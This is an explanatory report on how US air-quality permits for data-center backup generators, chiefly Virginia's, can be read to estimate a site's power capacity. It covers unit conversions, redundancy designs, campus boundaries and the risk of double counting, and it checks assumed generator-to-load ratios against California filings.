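# Backup generator air permits as an independent record of data-center power capacity

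## Why backup generators leave a public record of data-center size

A data center is a building or campus that houses large systems of servers, storage drives and network equipment. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, roughly 4.4% of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Nearly all of them keep generators, mostly diesel, to stay running when the grid fails. Diesel engines pollute, so the owner of a large set of them generally needs an air-quality permit from a state or local agency. The permit lists the engines and their rated output. Researchers and journalists have used those lists to estimate how much power individual sites can draw.

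### A figure that operators seldom publish

The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it needs, in megawatts. A small one needs 5 to 20 megawatts and a larger one 100 or more, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. For comparison, a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts.

The power capacity of a single data center is hard to find. Contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) complained in a call for mandatory reporting. Even which substation feeds which building is known only to the facility and its grid operator, so Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, had to infer the likely substations for 552 European facilities from open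 maps.

Researchers mostly fall back on commercial data. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, used information from private providers on 403 very large sites, checked it against satellite imagery, and found an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) uses a database from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which draws on site visits, briefings, surveys and public permitting records. The database lacks capacities for a good share of the facilities that predate 2015. Because commercial data can include permitting records, a commercial figure that agrees with a permit may have come from one and may not be an independent check.

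The federal government is only starting to ask operators directly about their energy use. In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of about 1,400 data centers. It acknowledged that no existing source comprehensively measures their energy use. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency would publish only aggregates. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) calls for Congress to make this kind of reporting compulsory.

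If Congress required operators to declare their data centers' power capacity and one declared 60 megawatts for a site, the official who received the form would have little to compare it with, since commercial databases may repeat what the operator said in a briefing. An air permit for the site's backup generators would be a useful check because it was written earlier, for a different agency and a different purpose. The permit's numbers also come from the operator, so it is less independent than a utility's meter. Still, an operator who wanted a low declaration to match its permit would have had to understate its engines to the air regulator too, probably years earlier, and would then be running engines that the permit did not cover.

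### From the substation to the server

Power reaches a large data center over high-voltage transmission lines, often through a substation on or beside the site, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside, some of the power goes through batteries to the computing equipment, and the rest runs the cooling plant, lighting and other building systems.

The generators connect on the data center's side of the substation, so they can supply the site when the grid cannot. The batteries carry the load while the diesel engines start, and then the site runs on the fuel in its tanks. Shreedhar and colleagues give the industry standard as 12 hours of fuel at design load. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in April 2025, data centers in both countries switched to backup power and kept operating, although Spain's grid took 16 hours to return.

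A data center's main generators are typically 2 to 3 megawatts each, while smaller ancillary ones power lights and security (Barnes 2025, *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*, a permitting consultant's presentation in Pennsylvania). JLARC counted an average of 54 permitted generators per site in Virginia, with a median of 35. One Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. The 2.5 megawatts is each generator's nameplate rating, the maximum output its manufacturer states. A site's generator capacity is the sum of its generators' nameplate ratings, which is 232.5 megawatts here.

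A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour is the energy used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. Generators are rated in megawatts, so their ratings help in estimating how much power a site could draw at once, but they are only a loose guide to how much electricity it uses in a year.

A power figure may describe either IT load or facility load. IT load is the power that servers, chips, storage and network equipment draw. Facility load is all the power the data center draws, including cooling and electrical losses, and its design maximum is the peak facility load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility load divided by IT load.

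A site with a maximum IT load of 20 megawatts, plus another 6 for cooling and losses, has a peak facility load of 26 megawatts and a PUE of 1.3 at that peak. At full load all year, it would use about 228,000 megawatt-hours. Real sites use less. Guidi and colleagues assume an average draw of 58% of capacity in their central case, which would be about 132,000 megawatt-hours a year for this site. They also run scenarios from 48% to 70% because nobody outside the companies can determine the exact figure.

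JLARC reports that PUEs of 1.9 or more were common at smaller data centers a decade ago, and that large companies now report fleet averages of 1.1 to 1.4. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) gives a typical range of 1.3 to 1.5 for Texas. Peak PUE, which uses the design maximum of both loads, can exceed the average because cooling equipment works hardest on the hottest days.

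Some published capacities cover a site's total load, while others cover only its IT load. JLARC's "operational capacity" includes cooling and building systems, as does the capacity that Guidi and colleagues use. The S&P database records nominal IT capacity, and the EIA's proposed threshold of 1 megawatt also refers to IT design capacity. One source would therefore list the site in the example at 26 megawatts and another at 20, and both would be correct.

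### Why a generator needs an air permit

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles. Nitrogen oxides cause most of the regulatory trouble because diesel generators emit far more of them than of the other pollutants, and because they help form ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The federal Clean Air Act sets minimum requirements, but state and local agencies issue most of the permits for data centers, as the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. Requirements vary by state. Texas, for example, lets emergency diesel generators operate under a standing rule, which reduces the paperwork.

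The type of permit depends on the site's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year under its equipment ratings and legal limits. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) notes that this potential can trigger the strictest federal requirements even if the site's actual emissions are lower. Since nobody knows in advance how long the power will be out, EPA guidance from 1995 suggests assuming by default that each emergency generator runs 500 hours a year.

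An engine's potential emissions are its power rating multiplied by its emission rate and its hours of operation. Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026), a campaign group's analysis, gives 2,500 kilowatts as the average generator size in Virginia's data-center permits. At an assumed round figure of 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, one such engine would emit about 8.3 US tons over 500 hours. Five engines would pass the 40 tons at which Virginia requires a permit. Thirteen would pass 100 tons, the limit that Virginia's data centers try to stay under. A site with 54 generators, the state average, would have a potential to emit of nearly 450 tons.

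Very few operators want to cross that upper threshold, because a major source under the Clean Air Act faces a longer review and stricter demands for pollution controls. A site whose permitted emissions stay below the thresholds can get a minor source permit more quickly, and S&P Global reports that data centers often rely on one for their backup diesel generators. To qualify, the operator of a big site accepts a legally enforceable cap on emissions, running hours or fuel, and the site becomes what lawyers call a synthetic minor source. In the example, the 54 engines would stay under 100 tons if each ran for no more than about 112 hours a year. That leaves ample room for routine testing, which Barnes puts at around 10 hours a year per generator. JLARC found that the Virginia industry's actual emissions in 2023 were 7% of what its permits allowed.

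The emissions tonnage in a permit is a poor guide to a site's size. According to the Sierra Club, almost every recent Virginia permit sits just under the 100-ton limit, so a site with 30 engines and one with 90 can have nearly the same cap. The permit's list of engines shows the difference. Because a cap on hours or fuel keeps the site a minor source, the operator has less reason to reduce the number of generators than the threshold might suggest.

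Most of these engines are legally classed as emergency generators. Federal rules let an emergency generator run without an hour limit during a real emergency, such as a loss of grid power, and for up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing. Up to 50 of those 100 hours can go to certain other uses. Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026) explains that operators may not run the engine to cut the site's electricity bill at times of peak demand. An operator who breaks the limits can lose the emergency classification for that engine. EPA also counts running under certain Department of Energy orders as emergency use. In the spring and summer of 2026, those orders directed some grid operators and energy providers to call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort in extreme heat.

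EPA also sorts diesel engines into emission classes. Tier 2 engines are dirtier and cheaper, and may serve only as emergency generators. Tier 4 engines emit far less nitrogen oxides and soot and, if certified, may also run outside emergencies. Some operators add exhaust controls to Tier 2 engines, which can cut those pollutants by up to 90% over long runs, but these engines are still limited to emergency use. At the end of 2024 nearly all Virginia data centers used Tier 2 engines, and JLARC found only one with Tier 4. The tier matters when estimating a data center's size because cleaner engines let an operator fit more megawatts, or more hours, under the same emissions cap. A certified Tier 4 engine might also be installed to supply everyday power, in which case its rating would not measure backup capacity.

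### From permit to load

A permit gives the capacity of a data center's backup generators, which operators size to carry the load. The generators must power the cooling as well as the servers, because servers soon overheat without it. The permit therefore indicates the peak load of the whole facility.

Engineering practice supports the link between generator capacity and a data center's peak demand. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a cost model of ways to power AI sites, sizes the diesel backup to meet the facility's full peak demand with one generator out of service, because any shortfall would breach the site's uptime requirement. It uses average demand only to calculate how much backup energy the site needs over a year.

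JLARC relied on the same inference. Its staff conducted more than 250 interviews, including with data-center companies and utilities, but still sized each dot on their map of Virginia's data centers by the diesel backup capacity in the site's state permit. In a note to the map, they warn that this capacity exceeds the sites' current needs for two reasons, which are also the method's two weaknesses.

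Generator capacity can exceed a data center's load, and one reason is that operators install spares in case an engine fails. Operators told JLARC that spares typically make up 0 to 25% of their backup capacity, so 100 megawatts of generators could back up a load of 75 to 100 megawatts. The Texas study describes a 30-megawatt data center as often having 10 to 15 generators, which at 3 megawatts each is 30 to 45 megawatts of capacity. An operator may also use physical or electronic controls to limit its engines' output in return for lower permitted emissions, and the nameplate rating then overstates what they can deliver. The errors compound when estimating IT load. If the 26-megawatt site above had ten 3-megawatt generators, treating their combined 30 megawatts as IT load would overstate the actual 20 megawatts by 50%.

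The other is timing, because an operator generally needs the permit before construction begins and may seek one for every generator that the finished campus will hold. JLARC notes that many Virginia sites have yet to reach their full build-out. A case that S&P Global reported in August 2026 shows how far planned generator capacity can exceed a site's early load. The utility Duke has agreed to lease and operate 57 diesel generators to power an Amazon-owned data-center site for less than a year, until a new substation and transmission line are ready. Amazon plans another 592 generators there as emergency backup.

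## What a permit states, and how states differ

One example is the air permit for Amazon's IAD-180 data center in Sterling, Virginia. Amazon applied for it on May 1, 2025, and the state's Department of Environmental Quality approved it on September 10 (Virginia DEQ, 2025). The permit has 19 pages and 32 conditions. Most of the conditions deal with pollution, testing and record-keeping, and nearly all the information about the site's size is in one short table near the front.

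### The equipment table

The table lists 29 diesel generators. Units 1 through 26 are 2,500-kilowatt Caterpillar 3516Cs, and Unit 27 is a 600-kilowatt Caterpillar C18. The other two, T1 and T2, are 2,000-kilowatt generators labeled "transitory". Amazon may run those two only to support the site, for instance as backup while it installs or services the permanent generators.

The 29 generators total 69.6 megawatts. T1 and T2 should be subtracted because they stand in for permanent generators, which leaves 65.6 megawatts. The permit gives no specific purpose for the 600-kilowatt generator. It is probably ancillary, and including it changes the total by only about 1%. The table also doesn't mark which of the 26 large generators are spares.

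Each row lists reference numbers, a description, a rating and an original permit date. Later conditions use the reference numbers to set limits for particular engines. The model name alone does not establish an engine's rating, since the 3516C appears in this one permit at both 2,500 and 2,000 kilowatts. A researcher who guessed the rating from the model name could be wrong by a fifth or more.

An engine's original permit date is the day the state first approved it. In a permit that the operator has amended several times, these dates separate the old engines from the new. The permit lapses if Amazon has not begun building the generators within 18 months of the original permit date, here by March 2027, unless the state grants an extension. The permit date is a poor guide to when work on the data center itself began. According to Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025), a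 developer needs the permit before starting on the power system but can begin on the server infrastructure without it.

According to a note under the table, its specifications are for information only and are not enforceable. This weakens the ratings as evidence only slightly, because the state can revoke a permit if the applicant knowingly made a material misstatement, and the enforceable hourly pollution limits depend on engine size. An operator that listed 2-megawatt engines and installed 3-megawatt ones would risk failing its first emissions tests.

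### Horsepower and electrical output

Each rating has two numbers, which for the large engines are 2,500 ekW and 3,633 bhp. Electrical kilowatts (ekW) measure the power the generator delivers to the building, and brake horsepower (bhp) measures the mechanical power at the engine's shaft. One horsepower is about 0.7457 kilowatts, so the engine produces about 2,709 kilowatts at the shaft to deliver 2,500 kilowatts of electricity. The generator loses some of the difference as heat, and the engine's cooling fan may use some too.

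Converting horsepower directly to kilowatts would overstate this generator's capacity by 8%, or by about 21 megawatts for a hundred of them. The error is 13% for the small C18 and 10% for the 3,000-kilowatt Caterpillars in a permit that Virginia DEQ issued in April 2025. Where a record gives only horsepower, converting it to kilowatts and subtracting 8 or 9% gives a close estimate for the large diesel sets in these permits.

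### Gas engines and turbines

Permits for gas engines are similar. Remington Technology Park, a data-center site in Fauquier County, has a permit for 24 Caterpillar gas engines. Virginia DEQ (2022) lists each at a "standby rated capacity" of 2,485 electrical kilowatts and 3,448 horsepower, for a total of 59.6 electrical megawatts. Converting the horsepower directly to kilowatts would overstate the engines' electrical capacity by only 3 or 4%, so a correction that suits diesel generators would be too large for them.

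The word "standby" also matters because manufacturers usually publish several ratings for the same generator set, and the standby rating, which assumes occasional use during outages, is normally the highest. An operator who ran the engines for long periods might have to accept a lower output. That could happen at Remington, because the permit allows each engine to run 2,000 hours a year and lets the company run them voluntarily, for example to draw less power from the grid at peak times.

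Turbine ratings are easier to misread. The permit that Virginia DEQ (2023) issued for Vantage's VA2 data center in Sterling lists eight gas turbines, each rated at 16.5 MWe and 161 MMBTU/hr. The first figure is electrical output in megawatts. The second is heat input, the energy in the fuel that the turbine burns each hour, in millions of British thermal units. This heat input equals about 47 megawatts, of which the turbine converts roughly 35% into electricity. If a permit gave only the heat input, a researcher would have to assume an efficiency to estimate electrical output. Treating the 47 megawatts as electricity would overstate the turbine's capacity almost threefold.

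The Vantage permit also lists 49 emergency diesel generators, with a combined rating of about 135 megawatts, and two more diesels that start the turbines. The total for all the equipment, including 132 megawatts of turbines, is 272 megawatts. Because the turbines and the emergency diesels have nearly the same capacity, they may well serve the same load, in which case adding them would double the site's apparent size. The equipment table alone is not enough to determine this, but the permit's conditions show which engines may run only in emergencies or for testing and which are there to start the turbines.

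### Limits, tests and notices

At IAD-180 each generator may run for at most 500 hours a year for all purposes, including no more than 35 hours of scheduled maintenance and testing. A tighter limit applies to the fuel that the whole site burns over any 365 days:

G₁ / 684,610 + G₂ / 892,217 + G₃ / 682,223 ≤ 1

G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the gallons burned by the 26 large sets, the small set and the two transitory sets, respectively. If the large sets burned half of their 684,610-gallon allowance, the other sets would share the equivalent of half an allowance. The formula keeps the site under its annual limit of 96.03 tons of nitrogen oxides.

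The permit also limits each large engine to 48.06 pounds of nitrogen oxides per hour. With all the permanent generators at full output, the site would reach its annual emissions limit in about 153 hours, well before the 500-hour limit. The 500-hour limit would matter only if Amazon ran a few engines much more than the rest. Eight large engines running for 500 hours each would reach the annual emissions limit on their own.

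The testing conditions are more useful for measuring capacity. Amazon must test the exhaust of six of the 26 large engines. Each test consists of three one-hour runs at 90% or more of the engine's rated output, unless the state approves a different pattern. The tester records the kilowatts produced, and the company sends the results to the state, so officials can check whether those six engines can deliver roughly what the table lists.

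Amazon must also notify the state when it starts installing generators in a building. Once it has connected them, it must report each engine's serial number, model year and maximum power. Unlike the permit, those notices would show how many of the 27 permanent generators exist. They are harder to obtain than the permit, and a researcher may need to file a freedom-of-information request. The daily fuel and running-hour logs stay with the operator, who must keep five years of them for inspectors.

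### Why the annual limit is a poor guide to size

Virginia data centers with very different generator capacities can have the same annual emissions limit, usually just under 100 tons of nitrogen oxides. Virginia DEQ uses a typical rate of 18 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour for a Tier 2 diesel engine without added controls. At that rate, 250 megawatts of generators running at full output emit 2.25 tons an hour and reach 100 tons in about 44 hours. Generators totaling 125 megawatts take about 89 hours, so the smaller site could run its engines for twice as long under the same limit.

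In December 2023, Virginia DEQ (2023) approved a five-building Amazon campus in Herndon with 106 permanent generators. The campus has nearly four times the generator capacity of IAD-180, another Amazon site, but both permits set the same annual limit for nitrogen oxides, to the hundredth of a ton.

| Site | Permanent generators | Generator capacity | Annual limit, nitrogen oxides | Hours at full output within the limit |
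|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon IAD-180, Sterling | 27 diesel | 65.6 MW | 96.03 tons | about 153 |
| Amazon campus, Herndon | 106 diesel | 254.6 MW | 96.03 tons | about 38 |
| Remington Technology Park | 24 gas | 59.6 MW | 18.24 tons | 2,000 |

Remington is nearly as large as IAD-180, and its engines are allowed to run for far longer, but its annual emissions limit is less than a fifth of IAD-180's because each engine has a catalyst that removes most of the nitrogen oxides. The same technology on a diesel engine cuts the typical rate from 18 pounds per megawatt-hour to 1.8, so 250 megawatts of such engines would take 444 hours to emit 100 tons. Virginia's guidance presumes such controls for data-center applications received since July 2026, so annual limits are likely to become an even worse guide to size.

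According to Virginia DEQ, the threshold for a major source of nitrogen oxides is 100 tons a year in Northern Virginia and 250 in the rest of the state. Two operators with the same engines in different counties could therefore have good reason to request quite different limits.

The hourly limits are much more closely tied to engine size. ALL4's *Air Quality Permitting of Emergency Generators Located at Northern Virginia Data Centers* (2020), an article by an environmental consultancy, reports that the state's northern office would rarely approve a new data-center engine that emitted more than 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per brake horsepower-hour. At that rate, a 3,633-horsepower engine would emit 48.06 pounds an hour, exactly the limit in both Amazon permits, and each 2,937-horsepower transitory set would emit 38.85 pounds an hour, also exactly its limit.

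If an engine's rating were missing, it might be possible to calculate it from the hourly limit, but only if that limit were the maximum allowed for the engine's horsepower. The C18's limit of 9.58 pounds is about a fifth below that maximum, and a catalyst would make it impossible to infer the rating from the limit.

The emissions ceiling is set per horsepower-hour of the engine's shaft output, which works out to about 8.7 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a site needs four 2.5-megawatt engines, each running for 500 hours, to exceed Virginia's 40-ton permit threshold, so a site with only two or three may never appear in the permit records.

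### What counts as one site

An air permit covers a "stationary source", which can be one building or a whole campus. State and federal rules both require regulators to treat polluting equipment as a single source if it is under common control, belongs to the same industrial category, and stands on properties that touch or are adjacent. Neither Virginia nor EPA has set a fixed distance for "adjacent" for data centers.

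Virginia DEQ's guidance uses the distance between property boundaries to help decide whether data centers with a common owner count as one source. Those less than 0.125 mile apart generally should, and those at least 0.25 mile apart generally should not. For distances in between, the agency decides case by case, using what it calls the "common sense notion of a plant". It does not intend to reopen past decisions because of this guidance alone, so older permits may group data centers differently.

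If a company owns two campuses in Northern Virginia that are 0.3 mile apart, each can probably have its own limit of just under 100 tons. At 0.1 mile apart, they will probably have to share one limit, and the company would need cleaner engines or fewer running hours. Virginia can also add together expansions made within five years when it decides what a minor source must do, so building in stages is not an easy way around the rules. That may encourage some companies to seek approval for a whole campus at the start.

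Estimating power capacity from a permit is difficult because the permit's boundary may not match the one used in any other source. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate* for the Gainesville Crossing campus names five buildings, each with its own company, plus a property owners' association. If one of those companies declared 60 megawatts for its building, the generator capacity for the whole campus could be several times higher, and both figures could be correct.

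Some permits let a researcher match generators to buildings. The operating permit for Digital Loudoun Parkway Center, a large campus in Ashburn, groups most of its generators by building. The Herndon permit, however, lists units 1 through 100 in a single row for five buildings, so dividing them equally among the buildings would be a guess.

### Replaced permits and double counting

Operators often amend their permits as they add buildings, and the new permit usually repeats the engines from the old one. Vantage's September 2023 permit for VA2 replaced one from April, and its equipment tables separate the new units from nine diesel generators that the state had approved in April. Adding the two permits together would count those nine twice and overstate the site's generator capacity by 25 megawatts. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the front of the newer permit, which identifies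 the one it supersedes.

Virginia's list now shows a second permit under IAD-180's registration number, dated March 16, 2026, for IAD-180, IAD-181, IAD-182 and IAD-183. The 65.6-megawatt figure describes the site as Virginia first permitted it and is probably well below what Amazon is now allowed to build there.

Checking for superseded permits does not catch every overlap. Digital Loudoun Parkway Center, where Digital Realty hosts equipment for several clients, has two permits on the current list. One is a construction permit from Virginia DEQ (2017), whose tables add up to about 283 megawatts. The other is a federal operating permit, required for major sources, which Virginia DEQ (2025) renewed in March 2025. The operating permit takes its limits from the construction permit without replacing it, and its tables add up to about 275 megawatts. Nearly all the generators appear in both permits.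 Adding both permits would give the campus 558 megawatts, about twice the real figure.

The 8.5-megawatt difference comes from four generators that appear in the 2017 permit but not in the 2025 one. Digital Realty may never have installed them. The 2017 permit included equipment not yet built, whereas the 2025 permit gives a year for every engine, from 2007 to 2018. Where a site has both kinds of permit, the operating permit is probably the better record of what is installed.

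### Finding permits in Virginia

Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), a public list last updated on September 8, 2026, has 195 rows covering 184 registration numbers. Each row gives the site's name, its registration and application numbers, the date and type of permit, the city or county, and the regional office. The list doesn't include the number of generators or their ratings, so a researcher has to open each permit and add up the figures in its equipment table.

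The list does not always name every data center a permit covers. One row names Amazon's IAD-116 and IAD-117, but Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate* (2025) for that site also covers IAD-128, so someone searching the list for IAD-128 would not find it. The dates can be those of the latest amendment rather than the first approval. Remington's row is dated December 2022, although the state first approved its engines in October 2019.

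The registration number is the best protection against double counting, because it stays the same when an operator amends a permit. Eight registration numbers have more than one row. Keeping only the newest row for each number would prevent double counting at Digital Loudoun, but it could omit generators elsewhere. Visa, for example, has four permits under one number, issued between 2007 and 2011. A researcher would have to read all four to learn whether the later ones replaced the earlier ones or added to them.

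Virginia DEQ also points the public to two online systems, the Permit Enhancement and Evaluation Platform and Virginia Permit Transparency. For sites that do not yet have a permit, its *Air Permits* page links to a spreadsheet of all active applications.

HB154, a bill in the 2026 legislative session, would have required data centers to report on a public website, within 24 hours, when their emergency generators had run. It would not have required them to report the generators' capacity. The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB154* (2026) shows that a House subcommittee voted 9 to 1 to shelve the bill, which then died in committee in February.

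### Permits in other states

Maryland's documents are in some ways more useful than Virginia's. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Permit-to-Construct Conditions*, a draft for an Amazon campus in Frederick, lists the generators by building. Building 152 has 26 generators of 2,750 kilowatts and one of 750, or about 72 megawatts. The draft also gives the period from the start of installation to expected operation, which is 2025 to 2026 for this building. A researcher could use the draft to estimate one building's capacity in a particular year, which is not possible with the Herndon permit.

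Maryland also publishes generator ratings before it approves a permit. Maryland Department of the Environment's *Notice of Air Quality Permit to Construct Application and Public Informational Meeting* describes Amazon's February 2026 application for four more data centers. It lists 92 emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts and six of 750 kilowatts, totaling 257.5 megawatts. Amazon Data Services' *Permit to Construct Application* (2026) is also public and includes a determination of whether the buildings count as a single source. Figures at this stage are proposals, and the company may still change the design or drop the project.

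Oregon has a simpler route for small sites. Its general permit, a standard set of conditions that any qualifying site can use, covers emergency engines with a combined rating of up to 3,000 horsepower, according to Oregon DEQ's *Assessment Report*. That is about 2 megawatts of electricity. One of IAD-180's large engines would exceed the limit by itself, so a big data center in Oregon needs a different permit. Virginia also has a general permit for emergency generators, but Virginia Administrative Code's *9VAC5-540-40. Applicability* sets the size limits in electrical output, so comparing the two states' thresholds requires converting one of them.

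Texas may have the least informative permit records. An operator who relies on the state's standing rule for emergency diesel generators may never need an individual permit that lists the engines. A large data center could therefore be missing from the state's permit files, or appear there only because of other equipment, so the absence of a permit would not show that a site is small.

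## From generator ratings to data-center load

An air permit's equipment table gives a site's generator capacity but not the load it backs up, which is almost always smaller. To estimate the load, a researcher has to assume a generator-to-load ratio, which is generator capacity divided by peak facility load. A site with 125 megawatts of generators would have a peak load of 119 megawatts at a ratio of 1.05, 100 megawatts at 1.25, and 62.5 megawatts at 2.

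### Spare generators

Engineers use N for the number of generators the load requires. N+1 means one spare and N+2 means two. Most data centers operate with N+2, according to Virginia DEQ, but the ratio of generator capacity to load also depends on how many generators the two spares back up.

Suppose each generator is rated at 2.5 megawatts, the average in Virginia's permits. A 10-megawatt load requires four generators, and two spares bring the site's capacity to 15 megawatts, or 1.5 times the load. A 100-megawatt load requires forty generators, and two spares bring the capacity to 105 megawatts, only 1.05 times the load.

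Operators can also divide a large data center into blocks, each with its own generators and spares. With 2.5-megawatt generators, a 10-megawatt block needs four plus two spares, so ten blocks would have 60 generators for a total load of 100 megawatts. A permit listing 60 identical generators would fit that design, but it would also fit a single block with 58 working generators and two spares, which could carry 145 megawatts.

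Some designs don't count spares in this way at all. Vieira (2017), in *Data Center Design Considerations*, an engineer's guide to the common layouts, describes several:

- In a fully duplicated design, known as 2N, two complete electrical systems serve the same block of servers. Each has a generator large enough for the whole block. They normally split the load, so during an outage each generator runs at half its rating, and if one system fails the other takes over everything.
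- In a three-to-make-two design, three systems share a load that two could carry. Each runs at about two-thirds of its rating.
- In a shared-reserve design, each block has one system of its own, and a spare system stands by for several blocks, typically four to six. Six blocks would need seven systems, or eight if the operator wants a full reserve even during maintenance.

| Design | Generators installed | Generators the load requires | Generator-to-load ratio |
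|---|---|---|---|
| N+2, one block of 40 | 42 | 40 | 1.05 |
| One reserve for six blocks | 7 | 6 | 1.17 |
| One reserve for four blocks | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Two reserves for six blocks | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Three-to-make-two | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| N+2 in each block of four | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2N | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Vieira finds that for large deployments a shared reserve costs less per kilowatt than 2N or three-to-make-two, mainly because it needs less equipment. For a large site of unknown design, a ratio nearer 1.2 than 2 is therefore probably a better guess, though some operators pay for full duplication.

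Permits might one day show which generators are spares. In January 2025, Virginia DEQ suggested that operators use cleaner Tier 4 engines for the N generators and cheaper Tier 2 engines for the two spares. The permit for such a site would distinguish the spares by emission class. However, the agency now presumes exhaust controls on new data-center engines, so sites that mix the two tiers may stay uncommon.

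### Generators for cooling and life safety

A site's ancillary generators run lights and security systems, and may also run cooling equipment or fire sprinkler pumps. Barnes puts these generators at 2 megawatts or less, so size is usually a good clue to their purpose. One exception is CA3, a data center that Vantage proposed in Santa Clara, California, which has 44 identical generators of 2.75 megawatts. According to the California Energy Commission's *Draft Environmental Impact Report CA3 Backup Generating Facility* (2022), 40 of them back up the data halls and four are "house" generators for the rest of the building.

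Redundancy at CA3 also differs between the data-hall and house generators. Eight of the 40 data-hall generators are spares, one in every group of five. Two of the four house generators are spares. The ratio of installed to required generators is therefore 1.25 for the data halls, 2 for the house generators, and 1.29 for the whole site.

The total should include house generators when it is used to estimate facility load, because the lights and pumps they power are part of that load. It should exclude diesel engines that drive fire pumps directly, which may appear in the same permit but produce no electricity.

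### Running below the nameplate rating

Vieira explains that a standby-rated generator can deliver its full nameplate rating during an outage, assuming its output averages about 70% of that rating and it runs no more than 500 hours a year. A "mission critical" standby rating allows an average of 85%, with only 5% of the running time at full output. To carry a steady 70 megawatts within those averages, an operator would need 100 megawatts of standby-rated generators or about 82 megawatts of mission-critical ones, before adding spares.

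At CA3, the spare generators already provide the margin between nameplate rating and continuous output, so subtracting for both would count it twice. Each generator has a nameplate rating of 2.75 megawatts and a continuous output of 2.2 megawatts, or 80% of the rating. When five generators share a load that four could carry, each also runs at 80% of its rating. Taking a fifth off CA3's 121 megawatts for spares, and then another fifth for continuous output, would give an estimated load of 77 megawatts, compared with the stated maximum of 96.

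A data center's maximum load can also exceed its generators' combined continuous output. Vantage's McLaren site, also in California, has 47 main generators with a continuous output of 1.93 megawatts each, according to the California Energy Commission. Together they could supply about 91 megawatts continuously, but the site's stated capacity is 98.67 megawatts. The maximum load presumably lasts only for the hottest hours, when the generators could run above their continuous output.

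During outages, generators often run far below both figures. The Commission's report on CA3 includes records that the Bay Area's air regulator collected from 20 data centers for the 13 months to September 2020. The sites had 288 permitted engines with a combined rating of 686.5 megawatts. Excluding testing and maintenance, the engines ran for 1,877 engine-hours and generated an estimated 1,575 megawatt-hours. Engines of average size would have generated about 4,470 megawatt-hours in that time at full output, so these ran at roughly 35% of their rating.

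That percentage is approximate because the larger engines may have run for more or fewer hours than the smaller ones. Three-quarters of the running time also came during the heat emergencies of August and September 2020, so it wasn't a typical year. Still, one would expect low output where spare generators share the load, tenants have not filled the building and servers are not all busy.

### California's filings as a test

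The best way to test an assumed ratio is to find sites where a public document gives both the generators and the maximum load. California has a series of such documents because its Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants of 50 megawatts or more, and a large set of backup generators counts as one. An applicant with a plant between 50 and 100 megawatts can ask for a Small Power Plant Exemption, which lets it seek local permits instead of a state license.

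These filings are for power-plant licensing, not air permits, but they cover the same machines, which can be checked at CA3. *CA3 Backup Generating Facility Small Power Plant Exemption* (CEQAnet, 2024), the Bay Area air regulator's notice of its permit decision, lists 44 identical diesel engines of 4,043 horsepower each at the same address. The licensing report gives the model as a Caterpillar 3516E, which Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) lists at 4,043 horsepower and 2,750 electrical kilowatts.

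The horsepower figure also shows a mistake in the licensing report. One page gives each generator a peak output of 3.75 megawatts, which would make the total 165 megawatts. A 4,043-horsepower engine produces only about 3 megawatts at the shaft, so it can't generate 3.75 megawatts of electricity. The figure of 2.75 megawatts that appears everywhere else must be correct.

The air regulator numbered CA3's engines as sources 68 to 111, so Vantage probably already had 67 other sources under the same registration, perhaps at its neighboring data centers. The Commission treated CA3 as a separate project because it shares no facilities with those sites. A researcher who added up the capacity of every engine in the air regulator's file and divided the total by CA3's load could get a ratio that was much too high.

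The table covers the three filings with the clearest figures and two more from the same series. It omits small life-safety generators. The last column shows how many main generators would be spare if the others carried the whole load at their nameplate ratings.

| Site | Main generators | Generator capacity | Stated maximum | Generator-to-load ratio | Generators left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
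| Equinix Great Oaks South | 36 × 3.25 MW | 117 MW | 99 MW | 1.18 | 5 |
| AVAIO Pittsburg | 37 × 3 MW | 111 MW | 92 MW | 1.21 | 6 |
| RB Inyokern | 40 × 3 MW | 120 MW | 99 MW | 1.21 | 7 |
| Vantage CA3 | 44 × 2.75 MW | 121 MW | 96 MW | 1.26 | 9 |
| Vantage McLaren | 47 × 2.75 MW | 129 MW | 98.67 MW | 1.31 | 11 |

The California Energy Commission gives the data center's maximum demand directly for CA3 and Great Oaks South. For three other sites, the documents give a capacity instead. The Commission lists a backup capacity of "up to 99 megawatts" for RB Inyokern, which was under review in 2026. CEQAnet's *AVAIO Pittsburg Backup Generating Facility* uses similar wording for 92 megawatts, and the entry for McLaren also gives a capacity. Commission staff define capacity by the building's load, so these three figures should be comparable to the maximum demand figures, but this is an inference.

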